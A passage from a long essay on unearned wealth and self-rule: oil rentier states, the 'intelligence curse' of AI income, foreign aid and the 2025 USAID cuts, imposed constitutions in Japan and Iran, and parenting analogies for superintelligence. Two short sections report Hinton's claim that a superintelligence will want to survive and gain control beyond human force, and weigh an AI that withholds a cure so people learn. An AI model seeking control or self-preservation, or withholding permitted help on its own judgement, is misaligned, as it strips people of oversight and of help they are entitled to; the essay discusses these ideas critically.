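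Scholars still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy, and Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, suggest that they may be further from agreement than they were a decade or more earlier. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil rents per head on three measures of democracy and freedom. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found apparent evidence of a curse when they didn't control for earlier institutions that favour democracy. Prichard, Salardi and Segal, in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, complain that poor data have hampered the whole debate. Other researchers think that events peculiar to the Middle East and North Africa have been mistaken for a worldwide pattern.

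Another possibility is that oil money stabilizes whatever government a country already has, an idea Brooks and Kurtz trace to several scholars. That would explain why oil has often accompanied autocracy in poor countries without threatening democracy in Norway. Guyana began producing oil at the end of 2019. Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that the money has not transformed its politics as theorists of the curse would expect, though a few years is a short test. Oil revenue has probably made it easier for autocrats to stay in power since about 1980, but the evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies is much weaker.

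### Ambition in the Gulf

Beblawi supported his psychological claim with a stock market boom in Kuwait. In the Souk al-Manakh, an informal market, speculators paid for shares with post-dated cheques, and young graduates left their jobs to trade. After the market collapsed in 1982, the government compensated "small" investors, including anyone owed up to about $6.75 million. Such compensation does not teach people that rewards depend on work. But people in countries with high taxes and many factories also leave their jobs to speculate, as some Americans did in the late 1990s.

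Survey evidence is more mixed. In *The rentier mentality, 30 years on*, Hertog (2020) found that many citizens of the Gulf monarchies make the kind of choices Beblawi described, yet an unusually large share say they favour hard work. They may only be saying what sounds respectable, but a graduate who believes in hard work might still take an easy government job if it pays more than a demanding private one.

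In *Bedouins into Bourgeois* (2017), the political scientist Calvert Jones studied government schools that the rulers of the United Arab Emirates had reformed, hoping to produce graduates who would start businesses and expect less from the state. Students at the reformed schools were more patriotic and more willing to volunteer than students at ordinary ones, but they were also more convinced that the state owed them a job, and no more interested in business. Both groups were citizens of the same rentier state, so oil money alone can't explain the difference. Perhaps students who constantly heard how much they mattered to the nation concluded that the nation should look after them. Nobody assigned students to the schools at random, however, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

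Beblawi also pointed out that foreigners did much of the productive work in the Gulf, and that for them reward still depended on work, although they had no political rights. Gulf citizens' leisure therefore came partly from natural resources and partly from other people's labour under unequal rules. Anyone troubled by that inequality has a reason to object that is unrelated to the citizens' lack of self-authorship.

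### Nauru and Norway

Nauru, a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres, had large deposits of phosphate, a fertilizer. Foreigners mined it for decades before Nauru became independent in 1968 and took over the mines two years later. In the 1970s its few thousand people had one of the highest incomes per head in the world. They paid no income tax and had free schools and hospitals, and foreign workers did most of the mining. The government spent lavishly and invested badly, including in an oversized airline and a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks. By the early 2000s most of the phosphate was gone, and so was most of the fund meant to replace the income from it. Mining had ruined about four-fifths of the island.

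Norway discovered its first large oil field in 1969. Its parliament created a fund for the oil money in 1990, and the government is supposed to spend only the fund's expected return, now estimated at 3 per cent a year. The fund invests only abroad and is worth well over a trillion dollars. Norwegians still pay some of the highest taxes in the world, and a large proportion of them work. In Ross's ranking for the mid-1990s, Norway was sixteenth for reliance on fuel exports, just ahead of Iran.

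Norway and Nauru differed in too many ways for a comparison between them to show that the use people make of a windfall matters more than whether they earned it. Norway had about four million people, a parliament that dated from 1814, and experienced shipbuilders and engineers. Nauru had about as many citizens as a large secondary school has pupils, and had just emerged from colonial rule. Norwegians also helped to build and run their oil platforms, so their wealth was less of a gift than Nauru's.

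Nauru doesn't fit rentier theory neatly either. It went on holding elections, and its politicians wasted the money even though voters could replace them. Its people now have very high rates of diabetes. Imported food had replaced much of the local diet, and mining had destroyed land where people could have grown their own, so idleness, which some visitors have blamed, isn't the only possible explanation. The comparison suggests that a people used to governing itself may be better at looking after a gift, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two countries, which differ in many other ways.

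### Lottery winners, cash grants and Alaska's dividend

Luck decides who wins a lottery, so comparisons between lottery players are much fairer than comparisons between countries. In 2020 the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini reported on Swedish players surveyed five to twenty-two years after a draw, comparing people who had had the same chance of winning. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, largely because they were more satisfied with their finances, and the effect showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

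The same three economists, with Matthew Notowidigdo, had found in 2017 that winners reduced their earnings by only about 1 per cent of the prize each year, so someone who won a million kronor would earn roughly 11,000 kronor a year less. Unearned wealth evidently doesn't ruin most people. Still, the winners had grown up expecting to work and lived among friends and neighbours who worked, so their behaviour doesn't show how a child would turn out in a society where everybody had won.

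Abhijit Banerjee, Rema Hanna, Gabriel Kreindler and Benjamin Olken (2017) reanalysed seven randomized trials of government cash programmes for poor families in six developing countries and found no systematic evidence that the money discouraged work. The sums were modest, so few recipients could have afforded to stop working.

In a larger American trial, which Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024, a thousand people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, while two thousand others received $50. Compared with the second group, the first worked about an hour and a quarter less per week and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Their income from other sources was about $1,500 a year lower, or 13 cents less for each extra dollar they received. They used the time mainly for leisure and didn't find better jobs.

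These results disappointed people who had hoped the money would free recipients to train or start businesses. They are less troubling as evidence about a given utopia, because a cashier who gives up part of a Sunday shift to be with her children may not have lost anything she valued. The trial would support the psychological claim if recipients had lost the will to do things they cared about, but an extra hour of leisure doesn't show that.

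Alaska comes closer to a gift for a whole society. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, from a fund built on oil revenue. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states and found no fall in overall employment, though part-time work rose by nearly 2 percentage points. They suggested that people spent the dividend locally, which created jobs. When Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half in 2016, it became one of the main issues in the state's politics. So citizens may watch a government closely because of what it pays them, even if it doesn't tax them. But nobody can live on the dividend, so it can't show what happens when work becomes optional.

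### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply rentier theory to artificial intelligence. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect AI to remove much of the need for people's work and taxes. States and companies that live on income from AI would then have incentives like those of an oil state, with much more at stake. The economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats economic concentration and the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. He thinks AI could also create a superabundant world with unprecedented freedom.

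Drago and Laine want to prevent AI catastrophes, spread AI capabilities widely so that individuals remain productive, and strengthen democracy. Their critics have mostly attacked this programme or its emphasis. The blog post *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* welcomes the three aims but doubts that voting and elected bodies can adapt, and proposes citizens' assemblies chosen by lot. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *The Intelligence Curse* complained that the series seemed to avoid the risk of human extinction. The reply was that most of the intended audience was not on LessWrong, and that catastrophes short of extinction were enough to justify the safety work.

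The analogy also has weaknesses that these critics don't address. Oil states sell to foreigners, which Beblawi thought essential. An AI company needs people in its own country to have money, unless it sells mainly abroad or to a few rich firms and governments. Oil also earns large rents because it is scarce, while rival companies can build competing AI systems and push down the price. If they do, much of the benefit will go to users, leaving less rent to support a ruler.

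In other ways an AI state could be worse. Oil states still need soldiers, whose loyalty they have to buy, and foreigners to build their cities. Machines might eventually do both jobs. Oil production also peaks, and Andersen and colleagues found that governments then tended to become more democratic, but there is no obvious reason for AI income to run down in the same way. Even the end of oil may not force rulers to depend on their citizens. The Middle East's record of finding new sources of rent is a reason to doubt predictions of the region's demise, according to a 2026 paper for Harvard's Belfer Center. Norway offers some hope for existing democracies, but its government has always needed Norwegians to work.

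### A gift that still needs its people

Like the second planet, a rentier state has great wealth that its people did not create, but the two differ in most of the features that rentier theorists blame for the damage.

| | Oil state | State living on AI income | Second planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gets the wealth first** | The government | A few companies and the government | The whole population |
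| **Who does the work** | A small workforce, with many foreigners | Mostly machines | Its own people |
| **Whether it runs out** | Yes | Not in the same way | Only if people neglect it |
| **Whether rulers need the people** | Less than elsewhere | Perhaps hardly at all | Yes, as workers and taxpayers |

The visitor gave the second planet power stations and the knowledge to run them, but only once. People still had to work in the stations, and the government still had to collect taxes to pay them. So neither the political nor the psychological claim gives much reason to expect trouble there. In this respect the planet is more like any country whose present citizens inherited their railways and waterworks than like Kuwait.

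Suppose the visitor had instead left one enormous machine that makes everything people need, controlled by a single ministry. Rentier theory would then apply in full. It would apply equally if the planet's own engineers had built the machine over four hundred years, because a minister who no longer needs anyone's labour or taxes has the same temptations in both cases. The visitor could reduce the danger by leaving a smaller machine in every village.

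## Foreign aid and modernization imposed from outside

Like oil money, foreign aid lets a government spend without first taxing its citizens. But aid comes from another government or an agency, which usually attaches conditions and may stop paying. People who live on aid therefore have to worry about how it affects their politics and how they would manage without it.

### Aid and the need for consent

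Moss, Pettersson and van de Walle (2006), in *An Aid-Institutions Paradox?*, warned that large amounts of aid could weaken the African states that donors wanted to strengthen. Like rentier theorists, they thought that a state with little need for taxes would have little reason to build good tax offices and courts. They expected some kinds of aid to avoid the problem, including debt relief, peacekeeping and campaigns against endemic diseases.

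The economist Angus Deaton made a similar case in the last chapter of *The Great Escape* (2013). The Oxfam blog post *Why Angus Deaton is (mostly) wrong to attack aid for undermining politics* quotes his claim that large aid flows remove "the need to raise money with consent". In *Weak States, Poor Countries* (2015), a popular article for Social Europe, he wrote that in some countries, mostly in Africa, aid often pays for more than half of public spending, and that such governments "need no contract with their citizens, no parliament, and no tax-collection system". Donors can't hold these governments to account in the citizens' place, because donors are under pressure at home to hand the money out.

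Deaton accepts that many people are alive today because of health aid. He also grants that giving money directly to poor people would probably help more at first, but he thinks they need a working government and that foreigners can't run their clinics forever. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, he would prefer rich countries to offer more scholarships, end farm subsidies that hurt African cotton growers, and stop selling weapons to violent governments.

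Deaton's argument is about a giver who pays year after year, unlike the visitor to the second planet. In *Nobel winner Angus Deaton on the technocratic illusion and economic development*, he distinguishes it from the more general argument that engineering solutions to poverty can't work in the long run, whoever pays for them. If the general argument is right, we should doubt that a gift like the visitor's could ever work. If only Deaton's is right, the gift could work as long as the people had to pay for its upkeep.

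### Whether aid makes countries less democratic

*The curse of aid* (Djankov, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2005) tested the political claim on 108 countries between 1960 and 1999. Donors might send more money to countries whose politics are already getting worse, which would make aid look harmful when it isn't. To avoid this problem, the study used only the part of each country's aid predicted by its income, population and strategic importance to donors. It estimated that a country receiving a lot of aid, such as Bolivia, Chad or Haiti, lost between 0.6 and almost one point over five years on a ten-point scale of democracy. A country receiving little, such as Chile or Malaysia, lost about a tenth of a point. The equivalent loss from oil was 0.02 points, so the paper called aid a bigger curse than oil.

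Their long-run estimate is hard to believe. It implies that a country whose aid averaged 1.9 per cent of national income for forty years would go from the average level of democracy to none at all. Mali received about 7 per cent from 1970 on, yet it had an elected president in 1999. Many countries in the sample had just become independent in 1960 under constitutions modelled on those of their former rulers, and many of these constitutions soon collapsed. Those collapses may account for some of the decline that the researchers attribute to aid, but not all of it, because they still found a negative effect, though a smaller one, when they started the data in 1965, 1970 or 1975.

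In *Does foreign aid harm political institutions?*, Jones and Tarp (2015) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied 104 countries between 1983 and 2010, combining measures of democracy, limits on rulers' power, political terror and judicial independence. More aid was associated with slightly better institutions. Most of the benefit came from steady funding for "governance", such as public administration and human rights, which made up only about a tenth of all aid. They doubted Djankov and colleagues' method because a country's income can affect its politics in many ways besides attracting aid.

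Their method had weaknesses too. They counted the aid donors promised, not what donors paid. They found no reliable effect when they tested whether the countries whose aid had grown most had also improved most. They also couldn't fully rule out that donors were rewarding governments that were already improving. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the periods studied, since during the Cold War donors often paid friendly dictators without asking much about elections.

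Later work mostly agrees with Jones and Tarp. *Aid's impact on democracy* (Niño-Zarazúa, Horigoshi and Gisselquist, 2022) covered 1995 to 2018 and found a modest positive effect, stronger for aid meant to support democracy, and no sign of harm. *Foreign Aid and Statehood in Africa* (2001) had already reported a small positive link in Africa. But the literature as a whole is divided. Gisselquist (2022) counted 64 studies of ordinary development aid, of which 39 reported positive effects, 30 negative and 13 none, with some reporting more than one. For aid to democracy, 26 of 32 studies reported positive effects.

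Deaton's argument also implies that citizens would lose respect for a state that foreigners pay for. Blair and Roessler (2021), in *Foreign Aid and State Legitimacy*, tested this with surveys, experiments and games in Liberia, and with survey data from six African countries. They compared American and Chinese aid and found little sign that either lowered the state's legitimacy, which if anything rose.

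But a government can become more respected and more capable without becoming more accountable. *Aid, accountability and institution building in Ethiopia* describes how forty billion dollars of aid over two decades reduced destitution in Ethiopia but also strengthened the institutions of a narrow ruling elite and weakened private business and independent organizations. The donors wanted less poverty and a reliable ally, the rulers wanted control of the state, and both got much of what they wanted. This is close to what Deaton fears, but the averages suggest it isn't the usual result, at least since the Cold War.

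### Ownership on paper

Donors had their own reasons to worry about projects that collapsed when the foreign staff went home. In March 2005, ministers from rich and poor countries and heads of aid agencies met in Paris and agreed on principles for better aid, the first of which was "ownership". *The Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness and the Accra Agenda for Action* (OECD, 2008) says recipient countries should exercise "effective leadership" over their development policies. These countries promised to write national strategies after broad consultation, turn them into budgets and take the lead in coordinating donors. The donors promised to respect that leadership and help strengthen it.

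The declaration also asked donors to base their support on the recipients' strategies, draw most of their conditions from those strategies, and use the recipients' accounting and purchasing systems wherever they could trust them. Donors were to avoid setting up separate offices for their projects and, in fragile states, to avoid bypassing the national budget or paying local staff salaries high enough to undermine national institutions.

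Ownership here means being in charge. The declaration recommends it because it makes aid work better, which is the effects view, and leaves open whether a clinic is worth more because its country planned it. It also leaves unclear who the owner is. If a finance minister writes the strategy with three consultants, the government may own it even though most citizens have never heard of it. And donors decide when to trust a country's systems, so they control how much of its leadership they have to respect.

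Both sides fell well short of their promises. By the OECD's own count in 2011, they had met only one of their thirteen targets for 2010.

### When the money stopped

On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a ninety-day freeze on most American foreign aid. In March his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the government was cancelling 83 per cent of the programmes of USAID, the main American aid agency. The government closed the agency on 1 July. Britain, France and Germany also cut their aid budgets. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimated that international health funding fell by 21 per cent between 2024 and 2025.

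Clinics run by American contractors closed within days. In South Sudan, according to Save the Children, five children and three adults with cholera died on a three-hour walk to find treatment after their local clinics closed. The freeze also interrupted the famine warning network that many relief agencies relied on, and ended American funding for the household surveys that many poor countries use to track child deaths, which made the effects of the cuts harder to measure.

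For that reason, nearly all the large figures for deaths are projections from models. A mid-2025 study in *The Lancet* estimated that USAID had prevented about 91 million deaths in two decades, and that the cuts would cause about 14 million more deaths by 2030 (plausible range 8 to 20 million). The study assumed that the cuts would last and that nobody would make up for them. In December 2025, the Gates Foundation estimated that 4.8 million children would die before their fifth birthday that year, up from 4.6 million in 2024, which would be the first rise this century.

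Some governments replaced part of the money. Nigeria's parliament added $200 million to the 2025 health budget, although the United States had spent more than $600 million on health there in 2023. In Ghana, President John Mahama told his finance minister to cover a gap of about $156 million, and his government stopped diverting part of the health insurance levy to other uses. South Africa already bought most of its own HIV drugs, so most patients could keep taking them. But it had relied on American money for thousands of health workers and much of its testing, and by the summer it had replaced only a small part of that money.

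African leaders were often less indignant than Western charities. Uhuru Kenyatta, the former president of Kenya, asked people why they were crying, since they paid no taxes in America and it owed them nothing. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, said that being hurt might teach Africans some lessons, and Mahama hosted a summit on "health sovereignty" in Accra that August. Kenyatta's remark is almost exactly Deaton's theory of the contract, applied to the donor's government instead of the recipient's. But it is easier for presidents to welcome a lesson in self-reliance than for patients in a ward that has run out of drugs.

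In December 2025, Kenya signed a health agreement with the United States of a kind that may replace the old form of aid. The United States offered up to $1.6 billion over five years if Kenya increased its own health spending by $850 million. That should leave Kenya less dependent, but a Kenyan court soon suspended the parts about sharing patients' data with the United States.

The cuts are strong evidence that aid had made people dependent, because a president abroad could shut it off, a power the visitor might also have kept. They are much weaker evidence that people would have been better off without the aid, since most of the patients who lost their treatment in 2025 had survived until then because somebody had paid for it. If Deaton is right about taxes, governments that now have to raise more money at home should gradually become more accountable, but less than two years is too short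 a time to tell.

### Japan after 1868

Aid usually pays for particular services. Historians studying what happens when a whole political order comes from abroad often look at Japan, which twice rebuilt itself on foreign models.

In 1868, samurai from a few domains in western Japan overthrew the shogun, the military ruler, in the name of the emperor. They feared that Japan would fall to the Western powers, whose warships had already forced it to sign unequal trade treaties. From 1871 to 1873, much of the new government toured America and Europe to study factories, schools and parliaments. Japan modeled its navy on Britain's, its army first on France's and then on Germany's, and much of its constitution on Prussia's. It hired thousands of foreign experts and replaced them with Japanese as soon as it could.

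Meiji Japan is the standard example of a people modernizing by its own choice, since the Japanese decided what to borrow and changed their minds when a model suited them badly. But few of them took part in deciding. Peasants rioted against conscription and taxes, and only about 1 per cent of the population could vote in the first national election in 1890. Itō Hirobumi and a few colleagues drafted the constitution in secret, and the emperor presented it to his subjects as a gift in 1889.

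The institutions also failed badly. The constitution put the army and navy directly under the emperor, which helped their officers escape the control of elected politicians in the 1930s. Japan had built these institutions itself, but they didn't prevent a war that killed about three million Japanese and many more people in the countries Japan invaded.

### Japan after 1945

After Japan surrendered, the American general Douglas MacArthur governed it for the Allies. He rejected the cabinet's cautious proposals for a new constitution, and in February 1946 about two dozen Americans on his staff wrote a draft in roughly a week. It made the emperor a symbol, renounced war and guaranteed equal rights. Beate Sirota, a 22-year-old who had grown up in Tokyo, wrote the clause on equality in marriage. American officials warned the cabinet that accepting the draft was the best way to protect the emperor,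 whom some Allies wanted to put on trial.

The Japanese changed the American draft of their constitution. The cabinet persuaded the Americans to add a second chamber of parliament, and socialist members added a right to a minimum standard of "wholesome and cultured living". A Japanese group had already published its own draft in December 1945, with a ceremonial emperor and power resting with the people, and the Americans had read it. The lower house, elected in April 1946 in the first election open to both men and women, approved the constitution by 421 votes to 8. But the members voted under occupation, and censors forbade newspapers to say that Americans had written the draft.

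The Japanese have argued ever since about whether the constitution is really theirs. The Liberal Democratic Party, which has governed for most of the time since 1955, has long wanted Japan to write its own. An official commission studied the question from 1957 to 1964 and could not agree. Its chairman, Takayanagi Kenzō, concluded that the constitution was a joint work. Defenders can point out that MacArthur told the prime minister in January 1947 that the Japanese were free to review the text once it had been in force for a year, and the government did not take the opportunity.

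Ordinary Japanese people have mostly supported the postwar constitution. In a newspaper poll of May 1946, 85 per cent approved of the emperor's new role and 70 per cent approved of renouncing war, though the paper had asked mainly educated people. In recent polls by the newspaper *Yomiuri*, about 60 per cent have favoured some revision, but about 80 per cent have opposed changing the clause that renounces war.

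Japan has never amended the constitution. In February 2026 the Liberal Democrats won more than two-thirds of the lower house under Takaichi Sanae, who favours revision, but an amendment also needs two-thirds of the upper house and a majority in a referendum. These hurdles make the lack of amendments weaker evidence of support than it seems. The constitution of 1889 also went unamended until the Americans had it replaced.

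A thought experiment in which the Japanese vote to adopt their present constitution again, unchanged, could separate the motives of those who want to revise it. A revisionist who was satisfied by this vote would have objected to how Japan got its constitution. But the Liberal Democratic Party's 2012 draft made the emperor head of state and created a "national defence force", so most of its supporters evidently want a different constitution, whoever wrote the present one.

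When critics object that a people did not make an imposed order themselves, it also matters who made the order it replaced. For Japanese women, the earlier order was something other Japanese had made. They had campaigned for the vote since the 1920s, but the parliament that Japan's own founders had created never gave it to them. They got it in December 1945, under the occupation.

### Iran's White Revolution

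In January 1963, the shah of Iran, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, announced a programme he called the White Revolution. It included breaking up large estates, giving women the vote, and sending young conscripts to teach in villages. The official count in a referendum was over 99 per cent in favour, an implausible figure. The reforms achieved much of what the shah had promised. Many tenants became owners, though often of plots too small to live on, and literacy and incomes rose quickly.

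The reformer was Iran's own ruler, so this was modernization from above more than from outside. But many Iranians saw him as America's man, because American and British agents had helped overthrow his elected rival, Mohammad Mosaddegh, in 1953, and President Kennedy's government had pressed for reform. Ayatollah Khomeini, a religious scholar, denounced the programme, and soldiers killed many who protested after his arrest in June 1963. The government exiled him in 1964 after he attacked a law that gave American military staff immunity from Iranian courts. He returned in 1979 to lead the revolution that ended the monarchy.

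Land reform and schools probably didn't bring down the shah by themselves. He had made it almost impossible for people to change his programme peacefully, and in 1975 he merged the legal parties into one. He also had oil income, which rentier theorists say leads rulers to neglect their subjects. The revolutionaries rejected the shah but kept some of what he had given. Khomeini had opposed votes for women in the early 1960s, but he urged women to vote in 1979, and they have kept the right since.

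| | Who designed the new order | Who could change it afterwards | Foreign pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Japan after 1868** | A small elite, from foreign models | The same elite, then also a weak parliament | Warships and unequal treaties |
| **Japan after 1945** | Mostly American officials | Japanese voters and their parliament | Military occupation until 1952 |
| **Iran after 1963** | The shah and his ministers | Mainly the shah | American advice and support |

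### Laws that moved between countries

Three cases can't settle much, so a larger comparison is useful. In 2003 Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard studied 49 countries, most of which had taken their formal law from abroad. They called a country receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to its own conditions, or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. They measured how well law worked in each country today, using ratings of its courts, corruption, and the risk that the government would seize property or break contracts.

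Law worked better in countries that had developed their own legal systems, or that had adapted foreign law or already knew it, than in countries that had received foreign law without adapting or knowing it. How a country had received its law mattered more than whether the law came from the English, French or German tradition. It also affected how rich the country became, because countries where law worked well were richer. The three researchers explained that people use a law, and lawyers improve it, only if it fits what people need and understand.

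This suggests that adapting a law matters more than where it came from, since receptive countries did well with laws that foreigners had written. But settlers in Australia and Canada knew English law because they had brought it with them, so it was hardly given to them, and the Aboriginal and Indigenous peoples on whom they imposed it did not know it. Countries that could adapt a foreign code probably also had more judges and schools to begin with, which would have helped them under any law. A sample of 49 countries is too small to separate these influences.

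### How far these cases are from the second planet

The cases suggest that an order supplied from outside does better when people can change it to suit themselves and remain in charge of it. The Japanese could do both after the war, while the shah's subjects could do little of either. Afghanistan after 2001 had an elected government and a constitution written by Afghans with foreign advisers. But donors paid for about three-quarters of its public spending, and the state fell to the Taliban within weeks in 2021 as American troops were leaving. Its collapse fits Mill's argument that liberty given to a people by outsiders does not last.

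Japan's two constitutions count against a simple version of the effects view, because the one that foreigners drafted has so far served the Japanese better than the one their own leaders drafted. The later constitution may have done better because it was better written, because defeat had discredited the army, or because the United States has guaranteed Japan's security ever since. American troops are still in Japan, and the constitution may have lasted partly because of them. Soldiers can't explain why the laws lasted on the second planet, because the visitor left none there.

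Much of what made the occupation's reforms work in Japan was already there. The country had held elections for more than fifty years, nearly all its people could read, and its own civil servants carried out most of the reforms. No donor has ever supplied a whole society, so we can't tell from history whether a people could run one that was entirely new to them.

The givers also had interests of their own. The United States wanted a peaceful Japan and then an ally against the Soviet Union, and aid donors have wanted votes, minerals and friendly governments. People who resent such gifts may resent the motives, and most of them also faced a power they couldn't safely refuse. The countries that could most easily refuse help usually needed it least, so poor peoples have very rarely been really free to turn down gifts of this size.

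## Parents, teachers and machines that do the work for us

Good parents usually want nothing from a gift except that their child should do well, so they are more like the visitor to the second planet than aid-giving governments are. They also hold back help on purpose. A father who could finish his daughter's fractions in two minutes may let her spend an hour getting them wrong, and most people think he is right. Some people conclude from this that a good superintelligence wouldn't do humanity's homework, however well it could, because it would stand to humanity roughly as a parent stands to a child.

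If the father holds back only because his daughter will need fractions later, he agrees with the effects view. If he would be right to hold back even if she would never need them, the argument gives some support to the final-value view.

### Guardians, trustees and helpful friends

Kant gave the best-known warning against guardians in his 1784 essay on enlightenment. He defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another person's guidance. He called it self-incurred when people have enough understanding but lack the courage to use it alone. They rely on a book for their understanding, a pastor for their conscience and a doctor for their diet. Their guardians encourage this by warning them how dangerous it is to walk alone, although they would learn to do so after a few falls.

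Kant was writing about adults who had already come of age, so he wanted their guardians to step aside rather than become better teachers. He also blamed people only for dependence caused by laziness or cowardice. If a machine understood medicine far better than any human could, a patient who followed its advice would lack understanding, not courage. Kant's complaint therefore applies to people who stop thinking about things they could still judge for themselves, such as how they want to live.

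In "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that adults must hold some of a child's rights in trust until she can use them. A two-month-old baby can't walk down the street, but someone who cut off its legs would violate its right to do so later. Feinberg discussed a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The worry is that a child prepared only for farm life can't easily choose a different life.

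A benefactor could violate a people's right to an open future by building institutions that nobody could change, or by letting their skills decay until they couldn't run anything else. The visitor did neither. The second planet's people have more choices than their hungry ancestors had, and they are free to scrap whatever they dislike. So Feinberg's right protects a people's later control over their world, and they can have that control no matter who made the world.

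Seana Shiffrin's work challenges the argument from homework. In a 2000 article on paternalism and contract law, she described paternalism as substituting your own judgment or agency for another person's, on a matter that is theirs to control, because you think yours is better. On her account, even refusing to help can be paternalistic. A friend who won't help you put up shelves because he thinks you rely on other people too much is treating you paternalistically, though he would not be if he were merely busy. A superintelligence that withheld a cure so that we could learn medicine would be acting like this friend.

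### Yudkowsky's extrapolated humanity

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asked what the first superintelligence should aim at. He thought its programmers had no right to give it their own moral principles, and that it should instead do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It should act only where those wishes agree. One of his stated aims was to avoid "hijacking the destiny of humankind". By hijackers he mainly meant the programmers, who he thought deserved no more votes than anyone else.

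He also wanted people to be in charge in the end. As they became wiser, their actual decisions would come closer to what they would want on reflection, and the system would turn into direct voting. He pictured the machine setting a few background rules that people could learn and understand, without managing the details of their lives. It would need much less certainty to stop something than to bring something about. A parent similarly grabs a child who is about to run into the road but doesn't choose his career.

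Yudkowsky thinks that if a friend hears your argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, though he mentions parents and children as a dangerous exception. But he doesn't think a genie helps anyone by explaining that a wish is fatal and then granting it. So until people had grown up, his machine would have some of a parent's authority.

The difficulty is that most of the growing up happens inside the machine, which predicts what we would conclude after years of learning and argument and then acts on the prediction. This is like Nozick's result machine applied to moral thought, because we get the conclusions without reaching them ourselves. As a partial safeguard, Yudkowsky proposes that the machine should leave options open and wait where the future depends on decisions that people haven't yet made and nobody can predict. He also lists self-reliance among the things he hopes it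 would protect. The machine should let people work things out for themselves if they would want that on reflection, but otherwise it has no reason to insist.

LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* names two main problems, that the programme would be extremely hard to build and that human values may not converge. It adds that Yudkowsky considered the idea obsolete almost as soon as he published it. But he kept the worry about humanity's destiny and raised it again in his later criticism of the Culture.

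### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, suggested at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that humans should stop trying to dominate AI and accept the position of a baby with an AI mother (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). He thinks a superintelligence will want to survive and gain more control, according to Fortune, so people won't be able to control it by force. The only case he knows in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," Entrepreneur quotes him as saying. He admitted that he didn't know how to build a maternal instinct into AI, but he expected most AI mothers to keep it once they had it, because they wouldn't want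 us to die.

The columnist Palmer called this far stranger than Hinton's usual warnings. Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, publicly disagreed with it and said AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, preferred to aim for cooperation between humans and machines.

A baby has some control over its mother, since it can get milk, warmth and company by crying, but it has no say in where the family lives. In the terms of the two planets, Hinton is offering people excellent care without later control. He is mainly trying to keep humanity alive, and someone who thinks extinction is the likely alternative could accept his offer while regretting what it leaves out. But real mothers also want their babies to grow up, and an AI with that part of the instinct would try to make itself less necessary.

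### What overparenting does

When parents do too much for their children, psychologists call it overparenting or helicopter parenting. Zhang and Ji (2023), in *Overparenting and offspring depression, anxiety, and internalizing symptoms*, combined 52 studies, with 20,357 people in total and average ages from about 13 to 26. People with more overinvolved parents tended to have more depression (a correlation of 0.15), anxiety (0.14) and internalizing symptoms, such as worry and social withdrawal (0.19).

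These links are weak. A correlation of 0.15 means that overparenting is associated with about 2 per cent of the variation in depression. If we split people in half on each measure, about 55 per cent of the more overparented half would be in the more depressed half, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Overparenting and Offspring's Mental Health*, found similar correlations across 44 studies, 0.20 between overparenting and depression and 0.16 between overparenting and anxiety. The link with anxiety was stronger among adults than among adolescents, which fits the idea that help does more harm as people become able to manage without it. Overparented people were also slightly more satisfied with their lives, with a correlation of 0.09. Some studies, particularly in East Asia, have found either no link or a positive one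 between parents' heavy involvement and mental health, perhaps because children there take the involvement as support.

Even the weak links may not be effects of parenting. About 83 per cent of the samples that Hu and colleagues analysed came from studies that measured everything at one time, so they can't show what came first. Zhang and Ji cite a study in which young adults' distress predicted later overparenting, so some parents probably hover because their children are struggling. Anxious parents may both hover and pass on genes for anxiety. And when a student rates both her parents and her own mood, her unhappiness can affect both answers.

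The findings on competence are closer to the homework case. According to Likelier's *Parenting in Overdrive*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies (McCoy, Dimler and Rodrigues, 2024) found small to moderate links between helicopter parenting and lower self-efficacy (confidence in one's own ability), weaker self-regulation and poorer academic adjustment. However, Howard, Alexander and Dunn (2020) surveyed 460 first-year university students in September and again in December and concluded, in the words of their title, that "helicopter parenting is unrelated to student success and well-being."

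Questionnaires on overparenting measure control as well as help. A mother who writes her son's job application may also choose the job for him. If her control causes the harm, the studies are evidence against a benefactor who stays and directs people, but not against one who hands over power stations and leaves.

### Struggling first or seeing the answer

Research on teaching gives better evidence, because teachers can assign pupils at random to different kinds of help. In 2021 Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur combined 53 studies comparing pupils who tried to solve problems before the teacher explained the method with pupils who had the explanation first. Those who tried first learned more, by 0.36 standard deviations, a moderate effect in education. Kapur calls this "productive failure", because most pupils fail at first and learn more from the explanation as a result. For children in about the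 second to fifth years of school, though, explaining first worked better.

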